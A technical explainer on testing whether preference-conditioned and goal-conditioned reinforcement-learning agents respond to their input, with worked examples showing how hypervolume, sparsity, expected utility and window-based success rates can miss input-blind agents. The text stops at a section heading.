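# Testing whether preference-conditioned and goal-conditioned agents respond to their input

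## Agents that take a preference or a goal as input

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, together with any machine it controls, is called the agent. At each step the agent observes its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end point. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions, and in current systems it is nearly always a neural network. The return is the total reward from a given step onward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the average return.

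In standard reinforcement learning, the reward, set before training, determines what the agent will pursue. Many newer agents take a conditioning input as well as the observation. The conditioning input specifies what the user wants on a given occasion, such as how much each of several objectives matters, which place to reach, or what instruction to follow. One network can then replace many separately trained ones, and a user can change the agent's behaviour without retraining it. This works only if the agent's behaviour depends on the conditioning input, which ordinary training does not guarantee. An agent is input-blind if it behaves the same way for every conditioning input.

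### Several objectives and one set of weights

The operator of a dam wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, and improving one often worsens another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use this case to describe how engineers commonly combine all the aims into a single reward, train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. This process is partly guesswork, and it leaves engineers to settle a trade-off that someone else, here perhaps a government, should decide. People's preferences also change. A commuter who is usually content with the cheap route may want the reliable one on the day of an important meeting, and an agent with one fixed reward needs retraining to adapt.

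Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards apart. At each step the agent receives a list of numbers, one per objective, and the totals over an episode form the return vector. Consider an imaginary delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements and earns separate rewards for speed and for safety. Suppose that it could drive in four ways:

| Way of driving | Return vector (speed, safety) | Score at weights 0.8, 0.2 | Score at weights 0.5, 0.5 | Score at weights 0.2, 0.8 |
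|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 2) | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Moderate | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Slow | (2, 10) | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Careless | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Careless driving is worse than moderate driving on both objectives, so no user has a reason to choose it. One return vector dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The vectors that no other vector dominates form the Pareto front, which here contains the return vectors for fast, moderate and slow driving. Which of these three driving styles is best depends on the user.

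The user usually expresses a preference as weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Linear scalarisation scores a return vector v by taking its dot product with the weights w, so the score is w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …. The last three columns of the table show these scores. With a weight of 0.8 on speed, fast driving scores highest, at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Moderate driving scores highest whenever the weight on speed is between 0.375 and 0.625, so the robot should drive the same way at 0.4 and at 0.6.

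Linear scalarisation cannot select solutions that lie in a dent in the front, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. For example, if moderate driving earned (5.5, 5.5), nothing would dominate it, but no weights would select it, because one of the two extremes always scores 6 or more. Linear scalarisation nevertheless remains the standard choice because it is simple and the weights are easy to read.

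Preference weights are harder to interpret when the objectives are on different scales. *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) gives an example with an energy-efficiency score between 0 and 1 and a latency score between 1 and 10. One action scores (0.9, 1) and another (0.1, 10). If the user puts a weight of 0.9 on efficiency and 0.1 on latency, the weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the agent picks the second action. It switches to the first only when the weight on efficiency passes about 0.92. A user who raised that weight from 0 to 0.9 would therefore see no change in the agent's choice, even though the agent was maximising the weighted sum correctly.

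### Training one policy for every preference

The common approach is to train a single preference-conditioned policy rather than a separate policy for each set of weights, because there are infinitely many sets and neighbouring ones require similar skills. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a new set of weights at random and feeds it to the network alongside every observation until the episode ends. The agent collects reward vectors as it acts, and in many versions a second network, the critic, estimates the future return on each objective separately. The training algorithm combines these estimates using the episode's weights, then makes the policy more likely to choose actions that turned out better than expected under those weights. Over many episodes the draws cover the whole range of weights, and the network should learn to drive fast under some and slowly under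 others.

In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues built a robot close to the imaginary delivery robot. It walks on four legs over slopes and steps, carrying two loose boxes stacked on a flat board. They sorted the rewards into a "move" group and a "payload" group, drew the two weights uniformly at random, and held them fixed during each episode. They also rescaled each group by its own running statistics before combining them, which guards against the problem of units. To cover the whole range of weights, they trained with 16,384 simulated robots at a time, twice as many as they used for a policy with one fixed trade-off. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a mobile robot that moves among people, with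 preferences over efficiency, speed and the distance it keeps from humans and objects.

The basic procedure does not force the network to use the weights. If the network ignores them and produces the same return vector v every time, it scores w · v in an episode with weights w and averages w̄ · v over training, where w̄ is the average of all the weights drawn. Uniform draws give every objective the same share of w̄, so training pushes such an agent towards whatever suits a user who cares equally about every objective. For the delivery robot, that means moderate driving. De las Heras Molins and colleagues train an agent of this kind as a baseline by withholding the weights from the network. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that policies that do receive the weights can end up behaving the same way, "ignoring shifting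 preferences to output a safe average behavior".

Designers know that an agent may ignore its preference input. In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained a walking robot that takes weights over tracking, stability and energy efficiency as input. They write that feeding in the weights "does not guarantee visible use of the preference input". They added a small term to the training objective that favours different actions for different weights in the same situation.

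### Training one policy for every goal

A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as input instead of the weights that a preference-conditioned policy takes. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a robot arm that had to push a box to a target position on a table. The target was random for each episode and stayed fixed throughout it, and the network received it along with the state. The reward at each step was 0 if the box was at the target and −1 otherwise.

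An untrained arm almost never hits the target, so with such a reward nearly every episode consists only of −1s, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A person can still learn from the miss, because the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Hindsight relabelling builds this reasoning into training. The program stores each episode with its original goal, then stores a second copy in which it replaces the goal with a state the agent reached later in the episode (in the simplest version, the final one). It recomputes the rewards for the new goal, so the copy contains a success. The swap is legitimate because the goal affects only the agent's choice of actions, not how the box slides. The learning algorithm must be able to use experience gathered under a different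 goal. In one test task, the agent had to turn one random string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. The same algorithm solved the task only up to n = 13 without relabelling and easily up to n = 50 with it.

Researchers have also applied hindsight relabelling to preferences, where the analogy is weaker: any state an agent reaches is a goal it could have been given, but a trade-off it happens to strike may be one that no sensible user would request. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) gives the example of a simulated hopping robot that has to balance speed against energy and falls over after a few dozen steps. Relabelling treats the trade-off achieved in those few steps as the one the user wanted. After many such episodes, the critic has learned about little beyond a narrow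 part of the range of weights. Across 36 combinations of algorithm and task, relabelling with the achieved trade-off did harm in 19 and helped in one. Using a blend of three parts requested weights to one part achieved trade-off undid the harm in 16 of the 19.

Goals can also be ambiguous, because "reaching" one can mean being there at an exact time, getting there at any point within a time limit, or returning to it repeatedly. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three meanings and proves that the best policy can differ between them. For instance, an agent that must cross a river can attempt a quick jump that usually fails or take the slower bridge, and which is better depends on how the designers count success. An agent tested under one definition may therefore look unresponsive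 because it has learned to reach goals under another.

### Ignored, reversed or too weak

Suppose that the operator of the delivery robot turns the setting towards safety as the robot nears a school at the end of the school day. The robot should slow down and leave more room. If the setting does nothing, the robot keeps the moderate pace it uses everywhere, and it looks competent to anyone who hasn't watched it at several settings.

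An agent can also ignore one part of its input while it responds to the rest. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained a preference-conditioned agent on a team battle game and ran it with 30 sets of preference weights. For each objective, they calculated the rank correlation between its weight and its return, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two rise together more consistently. The correlation was 0.737 for gaining experience points but only 0.056, or almost none, for destroying enemy towers.

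In the second kind of failure, the behaviour changes in the wrong direction, as when the operator asks for safety and the robot speeds up. In the same experiments, an agent playing a version of the game Snake avoided deaths more reliably as the weight on avoiding them rose (0.959), but earned less from eating the remains of other snakes as the weight on eating them rose (−0.655). The researchers suspect the design of the rewards, in which remains were worth 0.01, ordinary food 0.1 and a death −1.

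A reversal can also come partly from how the test is scored. When Namura and colleagues tested 21 preference settings, the trade-off was as intended at payload weights of 0.4 or more. Below that, the policy should have favoured movement, but the robot scored lower on both movement and payload because it kept dropping the boxes, which ended the trial. Dropping a box had not ended the episode during training, so the policy had learned to keep walking without its load, which the evaluation did not allow.

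The third failure is a response in the right direction that is too small to matter. A robot that slows by one per cent outside the school will pass a test that checks only direction. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining objectives when training a simulated humanoid to walk with adjustable style. Two of these methods did almost equally well on direction, with a higher weight bringing a higher reward on its own objective in 85 and 81 per cent of the pairs of settings compared. However, the size of the response differed by a factor of two, at 0.45 against 0.23 per unit of weight on a normalised scale. The drawback of the stronger method was that its changes also affected the other objectives more.

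How strongly an agent needs to respond to its input depends on the use. Mousa and colleagues found that, depending on the walking commands, moving a real four-legged robot from balanced weights to efficiency-heavy ones cut the energy it used per metre by between 11 and 30 per cent, enough for an operator with a limited battery to notice.

These failures matter because the conditioning input may be the user's only way to change the agent's priorities after training. An operator who doesn't know that the safety setting has no effect will rely on it instead of keeping the robot away from the school or sending a person along with it.

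An agent can ignore its input and still get a good average score. Suppose we score the delivery robot at each setting by that setting's weights, then average over all settings. A robot that always picks the best of its ways of driving gets 8.1. A robot that swaps fast and slow gets 4.4, which is low enough that anyone would investigate. The input-blind robot, which drives moderately at every setting, gets 7. That is 86 per cent of the best possible score, and a developer could easily blame the shortfall on slightly worse training. Hypervolume and the other standard multi-objective scores can also miss the fault. If better hardware let the input-blind robot earn (8.5, 8.5) with its one way of driving, it would score higher than the robot that responds.

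## How an agent that ignores its preferences can score well

The standard scores for multi-objective agents suit the many algorithms that produce a collection of separate policies, each with its own trade-off. The user looks through the results and picks one, and the scores let researchers compare collections by how good the available options are. Researchers use the same scores for preference-conditioned agents, where the user instead enters weights and gets whatever behaviour the network produces.

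To score a preference-conditioned agent, a tester runs it under a range of weights, records the average return vector for each, and pools the vectors into a set, S. For hypervolume and sparsity, the tester also discards every vector that another one dominates, as *C-MORL* (2024) explains for its own comparisons. The set does not record which weights produced which vector.

### Hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility

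Hypervolume starts from a reference point r that is worse than every return vector on every objective. With two objectives, each vector v marks out a rectangle with r at one corner and v at the opposite one. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. With more objectives the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume:

HV(S) = volume of the union of the boxes from r to v, for all v in S

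A set that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on the conflicting judgements of several people, attributes hypervolume's wide use to this property.

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions on the front. For each objective d, the tester sorts the n values on the front into order, s_d(1), s_d(2) and so on, and squares the steps between neighbours:

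Sparsity(S) = [Σ_d Σ_i (s_d(i+1) − s_d(i))²] / (n − 1)

Researchers usually treat a lower value as better, because closely spaced solutions let the user make finer adjustments.

Expected utility brings in the user's weights. For each set of weights w, the tester searches S for the vector with the highest weighted return, then averages these maxima over all the weights:

EU(S) = average over w of [the maximum of w · v over all v in S]

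Hayes and colleagues take the maximum because they assume that users will choose the policy that suits them best. That assumption is reasonable for a collection of policies, but in a preference-conditioned agent the network chooses for the user and may choose badly.

### An illustration with three agents

The numbers in this example are invented. Three agents have the same two objectives, and a tester runs each agent with five different weights on the first objective. The weights on the two objectives always sum to 1.

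| Weight on first objective | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| 0.25 | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.75 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.9) |

Agent A does what the user asks, so its return on the first objective rises with the weight on that objective. Agent B ignores the weights. Agent C has the same five behaviours as A but matches them to the weights in reverse order, so a user who cares only about the first objective gets the behaviour with the lowest return on it.

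With the reference point at (0, 0), the rectangles for A form a staircase with an area of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. B has one rectangle, with an area of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. At the five settings, the best weighted returns in A's set are 0.9, 0.725, 0.6, 0.725 and 0.9, which average 0.77. The full results follow.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
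| Hypervolume | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Sparsity | 0.065 | 0 ÷ 0 | 0.065 |
| Expected utility | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Realised utility | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A and C have identical hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility because these metrics depend on nothing about the agent except S, the set of return vectors. There are 120 ways to match A's five vectors to the five weight settings, from perfect control to complete reversal, and all of them give the same three values. The formula for expected utility does contain the weights, but for each w it uses the highest utility of any vector in S, whichever setting produced that vector.

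Controllability is a property of the matching between weights and returns. A score that stays the same under every matching therefore cannot measure it.

The scrambling argument explains why these scores cannot distinguish A from C. B scores higher than A on hypervolume and expected utility for a different reason, which is that its one behaviour is good. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, B gives the user 0.8, while nothing in A's set gives more than 0.725. A user who cares about only one objective is better off with A, which can deliver 0.9. B is a sensible choice if the aim is to serve a varied group of users better on average, but its score is irrelevant to whether the preference input works.

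Even B's lead on hypervolume depends on the tester's choice of reference point. With r at (−1, −1) instead of (0, 0), A has a hypervolume of 3.36 and B has 3.24, because extreme solutions add more to hypervolume when the reference point is distant. Hayes and colleagues note that testers may choose the point arbitrarily, and that one extra solution at the end of the range can raise hypervolume greatly even if no user wants it. They also object that hypervolume counts solutions that add nothing for a user with linear weights. Removing A's middle vector, (0.6, 0.6), would cut the hypervolume from 0.56 to 0.52 but leave the expected utility unchanged.

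### Scores that keep weights and returns together

Cosine similarity compares the direction of each return vector with the direction of the weights that produced it:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

Here |w| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tester computes it at every setting and takes the mean. Because each vector stays with its own weights, scrambling lowers C to 0.57.

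Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, report much better controllability than earlier methods. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, they measured it by cosine similarity. This is a weak measure because, when all returns are positive, no two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, and the returns of an agent that always balances the objectives are never far in direction from any weights. This is how B, which ignores its input, reaches 0.84. Without A's 0.99 for comparison, a reader might think 0.84 is a good result.

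The measure also ignores the size of the returns. If A earned a tenth as much on everything, its cosine similarity would still be 0.99. It also doesn't show the direction of an error, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out. At equal weights, returns of (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) both score 0.95, although they favour opposite objectives. An agent that follows its preferences perfectly can score below 1, because the best achievable returns for some weights may not be proportional to those weights. Basaklar and colleagues, who use cosine similarity during training as well, ran into this problem and fitted a correction that maps the weights onto the solutions the environment allows.

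Realised utility is the weighted return that users would actually get if they entered their own weights. If v(w) is the return vector that the agent produces under w, then:

Realised utility = average over w of w · v(w)

The delivery robot's average of 7 out of a possible 8.1 was a realised utility. In this example, the measure reveals C's poor performance, since C delivers 0.40 from a set of behaviours that could have delivered 0.77. Of the 120 possible matchings, A's gives the highest realised utility and C's the lowest, but B still scores higher than A, with a realised utility of 0.80.

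Splitting the average into two parts shows why:

Realised utility = w̄ · v̄ + Σ_d cov(w_d, v_d)

The first part sums each objective's average weight times its average return, and it reflects general skill. The second part sums the covariance between each objective's weight and its return, which is positive when the two rise together. The total is 0.58 + 0.18 = 0.76 for A, 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 for B, and 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40 for C. B scores higher than A, so enough skill can make up for a complete lack of response to the weights.

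Anyone reading a published comparison also has to check which quantity the researchers computed, because several papers call realised utility "expected utility". Bonin and colleagues, Ambadkar and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all define it on the returns that each set of weights produced. De las Heras Molins and colleagues take the maximum over the whole set, as Hayes and colleagues do. Huang and colleagues cite both Ambadkar's paper and de las Heras Molins's as precedents for their formula, although those two papers use different formulas. *C-MORL* uses both quantities in the same comparison. It scores preference-conditioned agents on their executed returns, and collections of policies by applying the evaluation weights to the stored set. This fairly compares what users would receive, provided that users of a collection pick the best policy in it.

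### A controllable agent against two input-blind ones

In May 2026 de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the standard scores could be used to identify the only controllable agent in a group of three. That agent used MOPPO, a multi-objective version of the widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and its network received the preference weights. The second agent was MOPPO trained in the same way but without the weights. The third was ordinary PPO, trained on the sum of the separate rewards. Neither the second nor the third agent could respond to a preference.

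The agents played three games, each with three objectives. In MOBA, a team battle game, the objectives were avoiding death, gaining experience and destroying towers. In Snake, they were eating food, eating the remains of other snakes and avoiding collisions. In Tetris, they were clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them.

For each algorithm and game, the researchers trained 30 agents with different random seeds and kept the best one, judged by its success at the game and its return with all objectives weighted equally. They then ran the chosen MOPPO agent with 30 weight vectors spaced evenly over the possible range, averaging many episodes for each, and ran the two input-blind agents 30 times as well. For hypervolume, sparsity and cosine similarity, they rescaled each objective by the lowest and highest returns that any agent obtained in that game, because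 the raw rewards differed widely in size.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Sparsity × 1,000 (lower is better) | Expected utility (higher is better) | Cosine similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO | 1.330 | 0.4 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| MOBA | MOPPO without weights | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| MOBA | MOPPO | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 0.5 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
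| Snake | MOPPO without weights | 0.310 | 0.4 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| Snake | MOPPO | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| Tetris | MOPPO without weights | 0.118 | 0.0 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| Tetris | MOPPO | 0.428 | 23.4 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

In Tetris, the controllable agent scored highest on hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity. Its hypervolume was more than three times that of either input-blind agent, but its lead in expected utility was only about 2 per cent. In MOBA and Snake, input-blind PPO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility. The controllable agent scored higher on cosine similarity in MOBA, by 0.848 to 0.788, and tied with PPO in Snake.

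PPO scored a hypervolume of 1.330 in MOBA. The researchers placed the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst returns. If that means −0.1 on each of the three rescaled objectives, the maximum possible hypervolume is 1.1³ = 1.331, so PPO must have come very close to the best observed return on all three objectives at once. This is plausible for a battle game, where a stronger player presumably dies less, gains more experience and destroys more towers. PPO is a real counterpart of agent B, and for these objectives there may have been little reason to prefer the agent that could respond to preferences.

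PPO differs from the controllable agent in two ways, since it lacks the weights and also trains on a different signal. MOPPO without weights is a cleaner control. The controllable agent scored higher than this control on hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity in all three games, so a developer who also trains a version of an agent without the preference input can get some information from the standard scores. In MOBA, however, the lead was only 6 per cent on hypervolume and under 3 per cent on expected utility. These figures come from one selected run per algorithm, not an average over the 30, so a change of seed alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

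A large lead over the twin can also be misleading. In Snake, the controllable agent's hypervolume was more than three times its twin's, even though the agent got a lower return from eating remains when that objective had a higher weight. Hypervolume rises when behaviours spread out, even if they don't change in the direction the user asked for.

Sparsity was the only score that distinguished the controllable agent from the others in every game, but it ranked that agent worst, because lower sparsity is usually considered better and the controllable agent always had the highest. An agent that behaves the same way 30 times produces 30 return vectors that differ only by chance and lie very close together, so its sparsity is low. High sparsity was therefore a sign that the weights had some effect, but not that they had the intended effect, since agents A and C have the same sparsity.

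*LEMUR* contains a similar case from robotics. One of its baselines, FPbRL, trains a single policy with a fixed rule for balancing the objectives, so the user cannot set a preference. On a task where a robot arm closes a drawer, this policy had an average hypervolume of 2.90 million. *LEMUR*'s own method, which trains six policies with different trade-offs, averaged 2.40 million. Variation between seeds could account for the difference, but hypervolume does not show that only the second method offers a choice of trade-offs.

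Researchers sometimes use hypervolume as evidence that a policy responds to its preferences. Huang and colleagues reason that a humanoid robot whose style preferences had no effect would score about 0.5 on each of five objectives, giving a hypervolume of about 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. Their policies had hypervolumes between 0.10 and 0.32, from which they infer that all of them respond. This inference holds only if a policy that ignores its preferences would score about 0.5. If it scored 0.64 on every objective, its hypervolume would be 0.107, above their lowest result, and if it scored 0.8, its hypervolume would be 0.328, above their highest. To support the inference, they would need to train such a policy and measure its hypervolume. Their sweeps of individual preferences are much better evidence that the policies respond.

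### What a sparsity of zero means

Agent B's front contains one vector, so there are no gaps to add up and n − 1 is 0. The formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Software or authors may still report it as 0, and because lower values are better, the input-blind agent then appears to have a perfect score. *LEMUR* warns about this and prints a dash for FPbRL.

Ambadkar and colleagues found this problem on MO-Humanoid-2d, a simulated humanoid with two objectives. Three of the five existing methods they compared with their own method, D³PO, had a sparsity of 0.00. They interpreted this as "total collapse to a single dominant policy" rather than as success. D³PO had a sparsity of 0.003 in the same units and about twice the hypervolume of the best alternative.

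The paper is probably right that the methods with zero sparsity collapsed, but the zeros alone do not establish this. Sparsity is given in units of 10,000, so 0.00 could mean anything below 50. D³PO's 0.003 is 30, and would also have appeared as 0.00 if rounded to two decimal places like the others. On another task, Minecart, D³PO has a sparsity of 0.00 and the highest hypervolume, and the paper does not call that a collapse. Better evidence comes from the plots of the fronts, in which the paper reports that several methods found only one or two solutions. Publishing the number of distinct solutions next to the sparsity would show which methods collapsed.

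The same paper contains a real example of a single solution outscoring several. Without the part of its training objective that encourages varied behaviour, D³PO collapsed to a front with one point on the humanoid task. It still had a hypervolume of 2.32 and an expected utility of 3.83 in the paper's units. The C-MORL baseline, which had a non-zero sparsity and therefore more than one solution, scored 2.08 and 3.54 after more than three times as much training.

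A front with one point does not prove that an agent ignores its input. An agent might return (0.8, 0.8) at equal weights, (0.7, 0.1) when the user favours the first objective and (0.1, 0.7) when the user favours the second. Its behaviour changes a great deal with the weights, but the balanced vector dominates the other two, so the tester discards them before computing sparsity. Conversely, the input-blind agents in the three games had fronts with several points, because chance made each batch of episodes slightly different. To find out whether the weights had any effect, the tester has to compare the spread of all the return vectors, including the dominated ones, with the spread from repeated runs at one setting.

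Papers also use different formulas for sparsity. Ambadkar and colleagues define it as the average distance between neighbouring solutions, without squaring. By that definition, agent A's sparsity is 0.25 instead of 0.065, so figures from different papers may not be comparable even for the same task.

### What the standard scores are good for

Hypervolume is still useful for tracking training progress. It rises both when solutions improve and when they spread out, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that researchers often plot it against training time for that reason. It is also a reasonable way to compare two algorithms that produce collections of policies, as long as the reference point and the scaling stay fixed. If researchers rescale by the best and worst returns in a comparison, adding an agent can change the other agents' scores.

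Expected utility is easier to connect to what users gain. In a dam-control example by Hayes and colleagues, one step of training nearly doubled the expected utility of the solutions but raised the hypervolume by only 30 per cent. For a preference-conditioned agent, expected utility is also an upper bound on realised utility when both are computed from the same returns and weights. The gap between them is the utility lost when the network chooses the wrong behaviour for the weights. It is 0.01 for agent A and 0.37 for agent C. A developer who found a gap like C's would know that the agent has good behaviours but does not use the weights correctly to select them.

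An input-blind agent has no such gap, because it has nothing to choose between. In that case, a measure of variety can help. Bonin and colleagues also caution that hypervolume and expected utility cannot distinguish a collapsed policy from a varied one of similar value. They calculate an "effective coverage" by finding the share ρ_k of all possible weights for which each solution k is the best in the set, then computing exp(−Σ_k ρ_k ln ρ_k). The result is 1 if one solution is best for all weights, and it rises towards the number of solutions as they divide the weights more evenly. It is 1 for agent B and about 3.8 for both A and C.

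Effective coverage and the gap in utility together distinguish all three agents in the illustration. In real experiments, though, chance differences between batches can push an input-blind agent's effective coverage above 1, and an agent's behaviours can be varied but poor. In one of Bonin and colleagues' experiments, coverage stayed high although the agent had lost at least a tenth of its utility at every preference they checked. Both numbers also combine the objectives, so they can fail to reveal that an agent follows two of its weights and ignores the third. The MOBA agent did this with towers, and only the rank correlations for each objective showed it.

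## When a high success rate hides an agent that ignores its goal

Unlike hypervolume, the usual score for goal-conditioned agents matches each input to the behaviour that followed. The tester gives the agent a goal, checks whether it reached that goal, and reports the share of successes over many goals. Under some rules for counting success, a high success rate proves that the agent uses its goal, but under a rule that benchmarks commonly use, an agent can succeed every time while ignoring its goal.

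### Goal sensitivity

Let J(g, h) be the agent's average performance when the tester scores it on goal g but gives it goal h as input. The success rate uses only the matched cases, J(g, g). Modirshanechi and colleagues compare these with the mismatched ones. They call a policy consistent if, for every starting state and every pair of goals,

J(g, g) ≥ J(g, h)

In other words, no other command gets the agent to g more reliably than the command to go to g. An input-blind agent passes this check, because the two sides are always equal, so the researchers also measure the size of the difference. Goal sensitivity, C, is the average performance under the correct goal minus the average performance under a randomly chosen one:

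C = average of J(g, g) over all g − average of J(g, h) over all g and h

The tester draws g and h independently, so h is sometimes the correct goal.

Suppose the delivery robot serves four addresses, and the tester records which one it is at after exactly ten minutes. The numbers below are invented.

| Goal given | Share of runs ending at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
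| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The success rate is the average of the diagonal, 0.7. The average of all 16 numbers is 0.25, so the goal sensitivity is 0.45. To check consistency, the tester looks in each column for a number larger than the one on the diagonal. There is none, so the robot is consistent. Consistency is a weak requirement, since the robot meets it even though it ends up at A more often than at D when someone sends it to D.

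An agent that fails the consistency test may still be usable. If a robot confuses two addresses, for example, the operator can swap the commands. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove more generally that if the user always sends whichever command works best for the intended goal from the current starting state, the resulting policy is consistent.

### Three ways to count success

The three meanings of "reaching a goal" that Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish correspond to three scoring rules:

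- Under exact timing, the agent succeeds if it is at the goal at step K.
- With a persistent goal, it earns 1 − γ at every step it spends at the goal, where γ is the discount factor. The total is the share of its discounted time that it spends there.
- With a window, it succeeds if it visits the goal at any step up to K. The tester may discount late arrivals.

Under exact timing, the success rate directly shows whether the agent uses its goal. Suppose there are N states, each equally likely to be the goal.

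1. Fix the goal h that the agent receives. At step K the agent is in exactly one state, so the probabilities J(g, h) add up to 1 over all g.
2. Their average over the N possible goals is therefore 1/N, whatever h was.
3. Averaging over h as well still gives 1/N, and this is the second term in the formula for C.
4. The first term is the success rate, so the success rate equals C + 1/N.

The same steps work for a persistent goal, because the shares of discounted time that the agent spends in each state also add up to 1. In the table, each row adds up to 1, and 0.7 = 0.45 + 0.25. An agent that ignores its goal scores exactly 1/N under either rule, wherever it goes, so any score above 1/N comes from using the goal.

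The theorem assumes that every state can be a goal. If the tester uses only N states as goals, the agent may end up at none of them, and the sum in step 1 can fall below 1. Goal sensitivity is then at least the success rate minus 1/N, so a high success rate is still good evidence that the agent responds to its goal.

With a window, step 1 fails. The agent can visit several states before time runs out, and each visit would count if that state were the goal. Without discounting, the sum in step 1 becomes the average number of different states that the agent visits:

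success rate = C + (average number of different states visited under a random goal) / N

An agent that tours all 10 states in 10 steps, in the same order whatever the goal, always visits the requested state within the window. Its success rate is therefore 100 per cent, but its goal sensitivity is zero. An agent that goes directly to the requested state and stays there has the same success rate but a goal sensitivity of 0.9. Discounting only partly separates the two. With γ = 0.9, the tour still scores 0.65, compared with 1 for an agent that reaches every goal in one step.

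Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that under the window rule, performance is at least C × N/(N − 1), so an agent with high goal sensitivity must also succeed often. Moderate sensitivity is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the best route to one goal passes through another. They also construct an environment in which the most sensitive policy does not have the highest success rate.

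Benchmarks often use the window rule without discounting. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test for robot arms, defines success as meeting the goal condition at any step within a time limit. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which tests robots that take written instructions, closes the loophole with a small change to the rule, counting a success only if the requested task is the first one the robot completes. Only one task can come first, so a robot that ignores its instructions cannot score above 10 per cent when there are ten equally common tasks.

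### Lopsided goals and unreachable ones

The 1/N figure also depends on the goals being equally likely. Suppose a robot can go to ten places, and 80 per cent of the test goals are in one of them. A robot that always goes there scores 80 per cent with no goal sensitivity. For exact timing and persistent goals, Modirshanechi and colleagues show that performance is at least C, the goal sensitivity, plus the probability of the rarest goal, and at most C plus the probability of the most common one. A score of 85 per cent on the robot's test therefore guarantees only that C is at least 0.05.

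Lopsided goals also lower the sensitivity of a perfect agent. If the other nine places share the remaining 20 per cent equally, two independently drawn goals are the same 64 per cent of the time, so an agent that always goes to its goal has a sensitivity of only 0.36. Testing each place equally often is better. If only lopsided results are available, a tester can compute the success rate for each place and take the unweighted average, which cuts the score of the robot with one destination from 80 per cent to 10 per cent.

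Sensitivity can be low because of the environment. If the agent's actions have no effect on where it ends up, the sensitivity is zero for every policy. In a deterministic environment where the agent can reach R of the N states at step K, the best possible success rate is R/N and the highest possible sensitivity is (R − 1)/N. For example, if the agent can reach four of ten rooms, a sensitivity of 0.3 means it has as much control as the environment allows. Modirshanechi and colleagues relate this limit to empowerment, an older measure of how far actions determine future states, which in this case is the logarithm of R. A tester can train a separate agent for each of a few goals, and if these agents also fail, the goals are probably out of reach.

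### Training an agent that never receives the goal

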